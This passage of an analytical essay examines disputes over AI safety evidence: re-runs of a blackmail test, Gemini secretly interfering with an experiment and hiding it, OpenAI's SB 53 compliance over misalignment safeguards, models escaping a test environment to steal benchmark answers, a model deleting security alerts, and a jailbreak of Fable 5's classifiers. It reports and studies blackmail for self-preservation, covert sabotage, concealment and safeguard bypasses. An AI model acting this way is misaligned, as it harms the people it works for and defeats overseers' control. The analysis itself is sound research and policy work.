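The percentages show how often each model did something coercive. The drop for Gemini is too large to be chance, but it may not have come from trust alone, because the trusting version also told the model that nobody was testing it.

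The 2% for Claude Opus 4 is even more striking, given that Anthropic reported 84%. Hryszko suggests that developers may have trained their models to avoid the behaviour after the study came out. That probably doesn't explain the Opus 4 result, because Anthropic says it trained only two models on similar scenarios, both newer than Opus 4. More likely, the rate fell because Hryszko had simplified the test, so that the model replied once to a set of emails instead of working through several steps. If so, a fairly ordinary change of format nearly eliminated the behaviour.

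Outsiders have also studied whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave the blackmail scenario to four models, none of them Claude, and collected 20 pieces of written reasoning from each that ended in blackmail. They cut the reasoning off just before a given sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the outcomes. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail affected the outcome more than sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which made almost no difference.

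The sentence about survival seems to have been closer to a rationalisation than a cause, though a journalist looking for a quotation would probably choose it. This result weakens one explanation of the behaviour but doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because the models still chose blackmail.

The re-runs also used different definitions. Hryszko counted espionage, sabotage and manipulation as coercive, along with blackmail. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the model to contact the person and imply that it will reveal the information unless they comply. Passing the information to someone else doesn't count. The two studies' rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

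All this narrowed the dispute somewhat. Claude Opus 4 doesn't blackmail people every time it has the chance, and how often it does depends heavily on the options, the format and the framing. But the behaviour wasn't limited to one peculiar prompt or one company's model.

Anthropic's explanation now partly supports both sides. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer post with the same title as Anthropic's summary, attributes the blackmail to gaps in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation where it could use tools, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. On this account, the scenario's story-like quality contributed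 to the blackmail, but the model would also be unsafe in any real situation it mistook for such a story.

### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the replies

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025), by twelve UK AISI researchers, criticises this kind of test. It compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes, such as a chimp signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimp and found that its trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs.

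Summerfield and colleagues think scheming researchers repeat several of these mistakes: they rely on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate their findings. They point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how likely they are to do so in a less contrived situation.

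They also object to describing models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". An actor who convincingly plays a gangster reveals nothing about how he behaves off stage. Some scheming tests have the same structure as a case where a model wavers between recommending two desserts because its instructions conflict, which nobody would call an existential risk.

One of the people behind the study agreed that the setting was unrealistic, and said they had stressed this repeatedly, but argued that Claude still shouldn't blackmail anyone in such a situation. Another commenter replied that choosing blackmail isn't seriously misaligned in an obviously invented dilemma designed to make blackmail as appealing as possible. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that these tests are supposed to show that a behaviour exists and what brings it out, not what a model typically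 does. It suggests measuring how long people need to elicit the behaviour, which would let outsiders check claims that it is "difficult to elicit".

Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases but reject the argument that catastrophic stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because weak claims damage the credibility of the whole field.

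Summerfield and colleagues' point about control conditions applies better to the system card than to the follow-up, which separated the effects of goal conflict and the threat of replacement. Outsiders then added more comparisons, which the released prompts made much easier. Summerfield and colleagues praise the field's high standards for releasing data and code. Their point about likelihood still stands, because none of the re-runs shows how often a real company's AI agent will discover both an affair and a plan to replace it.

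### The test and its successor in 2026

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never blackmailing. Like the 84%, this result is ambiguous. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on thousands of similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing as a result, but in situations very different from those scenarios it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which didn't get this training.

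In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples in which the AI avoided the temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people facing dilemmas worked equally well with far less text, and it improved behaviour more on a broader assessment. A perfect score is therefore more reassuring for a model trained in this broader way, but a reader with only the score can't tell which kind of training produced it.

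Publishing the scenarios may also have weakened the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four newer models and saw no harmful actions in 48 runs. It suggests that current training teaches models to refuse these scenarios because they have been public for so long. This is plausible, particularly for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the four. However, each model had only six blackmail runs, and seeing no blackmail in six runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 39% by the Wilson interval. Half of the blackmail runs also ended before the model gave a final answer, although its reasoning up to that point always rejected blackmail.

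Publishing transcripts had already caused Anthropic a more direct problem. According to the 2025 card, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's earlier studies, probably because its training data included the transcripts Anthropic had published. Anthropic says it largely fixed this before releasing the model.

In July 2026 some of the same researchers replaced the old scenarios with new ones in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). They used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates an agent's working environment, and put all their transcripts online. One co-author works at UK AISI, as the test's critics did. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had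 done in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 combined runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures, partly by adjusting the scenario while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might have failed in a version adjusted to them. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Readers can check these counts against the transcripts, but they would have to search just as hard for scenarios that make the other models fail to find out whether Gemini is unusual.

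## The GPT-5.3-Codex release and California's disclosure law

Outsiders who re-ran the blackmail test were arguing about how a model behaves. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a similar argument about test results was also about what OpenAI had promised to do in response to them. A California law, SB 53, had made such promises enforceable the month before.

### What SB 53 requires

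SB 53 places its strictest requirements on developers that build the most advanced models and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm ZwillGen explains that each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, handles cybersecurity and governs itself, and must review that framework every year. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

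These developers must also publish transparency reports on their models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, a report must include the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments, the involvement of any outside evaluators, and the steps the developer took under its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security.

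The rules differ for assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its own models. The developer sends summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries stay confidential. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks this ban, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2%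 of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

The law lets each company decide how capable a model must be before it needs particular safeguards. The state can then hold the company to its written safety policy, so the policy's exact wording matters much more than it did when the policy was voluntary.

### What OpenAI had promised and what it reported

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI listed two risks at that level. Attackers could do much more damage, and a model that also has "long-range autonomy" could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, leaving the company unable to track other risks. Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

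OpenAI listed these risks alongside the safeguards it would require. One safeguard, which doesn't mention autonomy, is protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) during "large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it described the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this caveat when he announced "our first model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

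| Issue | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | OpenAI can't rule this out, so it treats the model as High |
| Long-range autonomy | Part of one listed risk, absent from the list of safeguards | A condition for needing misalignment safeguards |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards to the High standard | Monitoring that OpenAI calls inadequate for a formal safeguards report |
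| Evidence that a model lacks autonomy | Evaluations showing it can't act alone as the threat requires | Proxy tests and expert judgement, with no robust evaluations |

### The Midas Project's allegation

Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards its framework required, and so had broken SB 53. The main public account is by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The published documents support the allegation in five steps:

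1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and wrote that doing so activated "the associated safeguards".
2. In the framework, those safeguards include protection against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment.
3. OpenAI was using the model internally. It named GPT-5.3-Codex in the card as one of its internally deployed models.
4. OpenAI reviewed what the model did internally only after the fact. It admitted that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.
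5. SB 53 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

The first four steps of this argument come from OpenAI's own documents, so nobody needed a leak or a technical background to construct it. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought a violation would be particularly embarrassing because the law requires so little. He pointed out that companies can adopt almost any plan and change it when they need to, as long as they follow it and don't lie about it.

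The Midas Project also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI had some warning, since it had written in its earlier card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future".

### OpenAI's reply on the wording

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had already written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

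The framework's structure gives this reading some support. OpenAI labeled the column of safeguards "risk-specific", and only one of the cyber risks it lists, the one that requires autonomy, involves a model escaping control. OpenAI listed no such risk for biology, and the same table includes no misalignment safeguards for High capability in biology. OpenAI plausibly added the misalignment safeguard for cyber to address that particular risk.

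However, a reader who looked up what OpenAI would do at High would find an unconditional requirement. When the framework came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the relevant documents weren't ambiguous at all.

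In a separate table in the framework, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that a model with High capability in any tracked category requires a misalignment safeguards report. Read literally, this requirement would have begun in July 2025, when OpenAI started treating models as High in biology. But the table describes how OpenAI might respond to each capability it lists, so the entry could just as well apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

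The Midas Project's interpretation fits the plain text better, and OpenAI's fits the apparent purpose. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had explained the condition before it had a model for which that explanation was convenient.

It is also unclear which document the law covers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate and shorter policy, OpenAI identifies that policy as its framework under SB 53. It contains no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards during internal deployment. The policy is undated, and although it existed by late May 2026, it is unclear whether it applied in February. If it did, OpenAI could argue that breaking a promise in the *Preparedness Framework* didn't violate SB 53's duty to follow one's framework. The Midas Project could answer that OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices.

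### What the tests showed about autonomy

OpenAI's other argument was factual. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In the card, OpenAI gave Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, as an example of a proxy. It acknowledged that it lacked robust evaluations and a robust threshold for long-range autonomy.

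The best evidence for OpenAI came from Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of the model. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports persistent weaknesses in long-horizon planning. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to make it continue.

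Other results in the same card suggest the opposite. OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government tester, observed that the model was still finding new results after at least 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log that the designers had accidentally left exposed, and used it to delete the alerts. This is a small-scale version of the behaviour the framework warns about, although the model was attacking a test target, not OpenAI's own monitoring.

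Apollo Research also gave the model an average best-of-ten score of 0.88 for sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument relied partly on that inability. But Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage, and the tasks were short, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would choose sabotage or could sustain it.

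The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a cyberattack alone, since a model can lead a benchmark without having that ability, but it is a better reason to doubt that OpenAI could confidently rule the ability out.

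OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, yet it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it. The results from Irregular may justify some of this difference, but OpenAI didn't explain why it treated the two cases differently.

### What more test data could have settled

Better tests could have settled much of the argument about autonomy. OpenAI could have stated what success rate would count as long-range autonomy, then had the model run long simulated attacks without human help and published how often it succeeded. Transcripts of Irregular's tests would also have helped by showing whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because it stopped attempting the task.

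The evidence for what OpenAI had committed itself to in April 2025 is the text, its drafting history and perhaps a court's interpretation. No test could show it, but clear test results would have made the wording matter much less. In an appendix, OpenAI described the safeguards it would accept. It listed a lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims that could show a misaligned model was safe enough, and autonomy evaluations as the evidence for that claim.

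| Evidence on autonomy | If safeguards depend on autonomy (OpenAI) | If High alone requires safeguards (The Midas Project) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly present | Required | Required |
| Clearly absent | Not required | Required, but the tests could largely satisfy the requirement |
| Unclear, as in February 2026 | Not required, according to OpenAI | Required, and proxy tests may not be enough |

The two readings lead to very different results only in the last row. If tests had clearly shown autonomy, OpenAI would have needed safeguards on either reading. If they had clearly ruled it out, OpenAI might still have owed a formal report, but it would have had the evidence for one. The dispute lasted because the tests were inconclusive and the text was unclear about whether OpenAI needed safeguards in that case.

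### What regulators and OpenAI did afterwards

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. As of December 2026, neither California nor any other authority appears to have publicly taken action over GPT-5.3-Codex. A confidential investigation is still possible, so the lack of public action doesn't show that the Attorney General accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

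In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to a hacking test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) tells the company that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. The letter concerns the breach, not the February release.

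The breach revived the argument about autonomy. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that OpenAI's own condition for them seemed to be met. That was a fair question about the newer models, but the breach is only weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was older and less capable.

The breach also led to another dispute about wording. Under the framework, one way for a model to reach Critical, the level above High, is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Several experts thought the breach met the Critical standard. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but told Nolan for a follow-up article in July that it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. Technical details of the breach could show how severe the flaws were, but not how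 many severe flaws OpenAI meant to require.

In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No revised version seems to have appeared by December. OpenAI was still linking to the April 2025 version on 1 September, and its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described the company's approach to internal deployment without announcing a new framework.

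OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its wording. In August it said that it was monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, its next major model, for misalignment and risky actions, including during training and evaluation. The monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity, which the February system couldn't do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. This monitoring is much closer to what The Midas Project had wanted, but OpenAI introduced it after a serious breach, so the watchdog's complaint may have had little influence on the decision.

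### Whether the law rewards vagueness

When a company publishes specific commitments and admits specific shortcomings, critics can easily compare the two. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring was central to the allegation. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to publish that admission, since risk assessments of internal use go to the state confidentially. If OpenAI had written only that it "monitors internal use and takes appropriate precautions", The Midas Project would have had far less to cite.

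The *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded in a way that carries less legal risk for OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment", while the newer document commits OpenAI to mitigations suited to the model and its deployment "as appropriate". OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. An outsider would struggle to prove that the company had broken such commitments. But OpenAI wrote the document partly to summarise its compliance with the EU's code of practice, and the vaguer wording may predate the allegation, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its commitments because of the criticism.

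SB 53 gives companies some reason to be candid. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation of the framework and the limits of its tests, which makes it harder to accuse the company of misleading anyone about its compliance but easier to accuse it of failing to comply. A vague statement is safer against the charge of non-compliance, but it could mislead readers if it conceals a known gap. The law sets the same modest maximum penalty for both offences, and outsiders would find it much harder to discover a concealed gap than to quote a company's admission of one.

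OpenAI's later behaviour is some evidence that the incentive is not very strong. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach Critical. The company had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the announcement invited the kind of scrutiny it had faced in February. But by then the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to its models' hacking abilities, and saying nothing might have done more damage.

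Vagueness also draws criticism when something goes wrong. After the breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Critics had made similar complaints about OpenAI's undefined thresholds in 2025. These complaints hurt a company's reputation, but under SB 53 they are less dangerous than an accusation that it broke a specific rule.

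In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once lobbied against. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a specific rule for every large developer would make vagueness less advantageous, because a company could no longer avoid the duty by leaving it out of its own framework.

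## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from every user for almost three weeks. The government had acted in less than a day on a test report that hardly anyone outside the dispute could read. The two sides disagreed about whether a jailbreak of the model was dangerous, and outsiders mostly had to judge the jailbreak from other people's descriptions. In the California case, anyone could use OpenAI's own documents to check the complaint, but the state took no visible action on it.

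### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it released a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's classifiers were the main reason ordinary users could not access Mythos 5's hacking skills through it.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened next. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and that nobody had objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

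Accounts of what happened that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that officials demanded a fix or a withdrawal, and that the warning came with no prior communication, according to a source familiar with Anthropic.

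The written order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

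On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic had published at launch

Outsiders already had the system card and a launch announcement. Anthropic had reported over 1,000 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It had also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic had warned that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

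Both sides could cite this. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so the discovery of one didn't contradict its safety claim. A worried official could answer that Anthropic had released the model knowing that its safeguards would sometimes fail and that a government laboratory had already made progress toward bypassing them.

The hours of testing offer limited reassurance. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 334 hours. After the release, a hundred skilled people could put in 334 hours in one afternoon. Anthropic's June statement cited "thousands of hours in total", which would lower the maximum rate, but users could still put in that many hours quickly. The assumption of a constant rate is also crude, because testers who have made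 progress are more likely to succeed in their next hour than those starting from nothing. UK AISI's partial progress was therefore probably more informative than the total number of hours.

None of this evidence directly addressed Amazon's finding. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, and a count of universal jailbreaks can't show how much a narrow one would help an attacker.

### Descriptions of a report that few people had read

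The directive contained no technical details. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

Anthropic had privately shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She wrote in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. It is unclear whether Amazon ever published the report. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) still called the finding "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", which suggests that even jailbreak specialists had not been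 able to check it.

Everyone else had to rely on summaries, which varied a lot. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that disclosed a connection to Amazon's board, gave one of the more alarming summaries after the dispute was over.

| Source | What Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Axios, citing people familiar with the matter | Access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security |
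| Anthropic, 12 June | A small number of known, minor vulnerabilities |
| Moussouris, in the Washington Examiner | Output that could be used to find known or planted flaws and turned into proof-of-concept code |
| Anthropic, 30 June | Several vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
| *Fable's Return and Fallout* | Information about how to conduct a cyberattack |

Anthropic's first statement, unlike its later description, didn't mention that Fable 5 had produced exploit code. Anthropic wrote it within hours of the order, so the omission may not have been deliberate. Moussouris hinted at the code the next day. But a reader who relied on Anthropic would have thought for more than two weeks that the model had only found flaws, and would have needed the report to learn otherwise.

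### The administration's case

David Sacks, by then the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He said he believed this account to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

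Sacks's account and Anthropic's are easier to reconcile than they seem. Anthropic kept the model online until the order came and argued that the jailbreak wasn't serious. But if it had only 90 minutes, it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model amounted to a demand to withdraw it, at least temporarily. "Refused to fix" therefore makes Anthropic sound more stubborn than the known facts support. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained more mildly to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have paused access while it investigated.

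The administration's best argument was that if outsiders could get past the safeguards around Mythos in one place within days, they might get past them elsewhere. This argument didn't depend on the particular flaws that Amazon's researchers found. According to Sacks, Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could find the same flaws, because getting past its safeguards wouldn't expose capabilities as dangerous as those of Mythos.

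Amazon's involvement strengthens this argument somewhat. The company had invested billions in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal, so it probably thought the problem was serious. However, it could still have misjudged how much its own test showed.

The government may also have had other reasons. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher's jailbreak claim. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If such suspicions did influence the decision, even a complete rebuttal of Amazon's report would have answered only part of the government's case.

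### Anthropic's case and Moussouris's review

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, exposed only minor flaws and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It added that if every company had to recall models over findings of this kind, essentially all new releases would stop.

Moussouris largely agreed. She reported that the researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and that getting usable scripts had taken several manual steps. In her view, the model had done what defenders need it to do, and nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing software. She told the Washington Examiner that the order was "a misread of the research paper".

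She had designed vulnerability programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon and served on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was well qualified to judge. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she had spent years trying to narrow export controls on security tools. Her description of what the researchers tested is more useful to outsiders than her verdict on the order, because it depends much less on her views about export controls.

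The administration seems to have been unwilling to rely on the only outside expert known to have read the report. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The source thought Anthropic's decision to consult her might have contributed to the controls. It also didn't help that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis.

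About 100 security professionals then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence that many practitioners already used AI for this kind of work, but they couldn't confirm what had happened in the disputed test.

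### Why the comparator mattered

The uplift from the jailbroken Fable 5 depends on what an attacker would otherwise use. It would give some help to an attacker with no AI at all, but might give none to one who has another current model. Both sides could therefore accept every result in Amazon's report and still disagree about the danger.

Anthropic published its own comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company named eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

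Anthropic ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It didn't publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates, so readers can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 succeeded at once or after many tries. No independent rerun appears to be public. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris judged that other frontier models would find the same bugs, but she described no test. The letter's signatories made a similar claim without having seen the bugs.

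Amazon's report may have contained the most useful independent evidence. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model. Results for Opus would provide a comparison from a party other than Anthropic, and Amazon could have published them without revealing how it got past the safeguards.

Anthropic's claim is plausible, because finding known flaws is a common use of these models. But it supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic drew. If even Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration, the exercise was too easy to reveal differences between the models, much like the virology questions on which o1 and o3 got the same score. Fable 5 would have found the known flaws whether the bypass had exposed all of Mythos's hacking ability or only routine ability, so by Bayes' rule a reader has almost no reason to favour either possibility.

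A better test would have used the bypass on difficult, unpublished vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can't find. Anthropic wrote that the bypass had exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities but didn't report such a test. Amazon's report discussed no new flaws in real code, which fits Anthropic's view, but the researchers may not have looked for any.

Anthropic's later account of its classifiers also appears to conflict with its defence. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that it expects Fable 5 to block, and writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it described Amazon's technique as involving "only" routine defensive work. Both can be true if writing code that demonstrates a known, minor flaw doesn't count as developing an exploit. Otherwise, the safeguards failed to block something they were designed to block, even if the failure gave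 attackers nothing new.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the report and the evidence together for about two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

That last claim matters as much as the percentage. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated misuse. Still, a reader can't interpret the 99% figure without knowing what gets through. The figure also covers only this technique.

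When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little capability because of the fix. The fix makes more sense as a repair to the barrier around Mythos, which the administration had said it was worried about.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". This would be valuable outside support, but it is Anthropic's paraphrase of a government body it had just negotiated with. CAISI's reported view is also about the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't confirm the comparison between models. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to understand why its parent department imposed the controls.

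Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, and wrote in July that it was slowing down defenders. She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but that prediction looks too strong if the 99% figure is accurate.

Neither side publicly changed its interpretation. Anthropic still maintained that the bypass was minor, while the government got the fix that Sacks had set as the condition for lifting the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". That description fits either interpretation of the original evidence.

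Anthropic also promised US officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. UK AISI's partial success had been one of the most informative disclosures at launch, but in September Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Scoring the bypass

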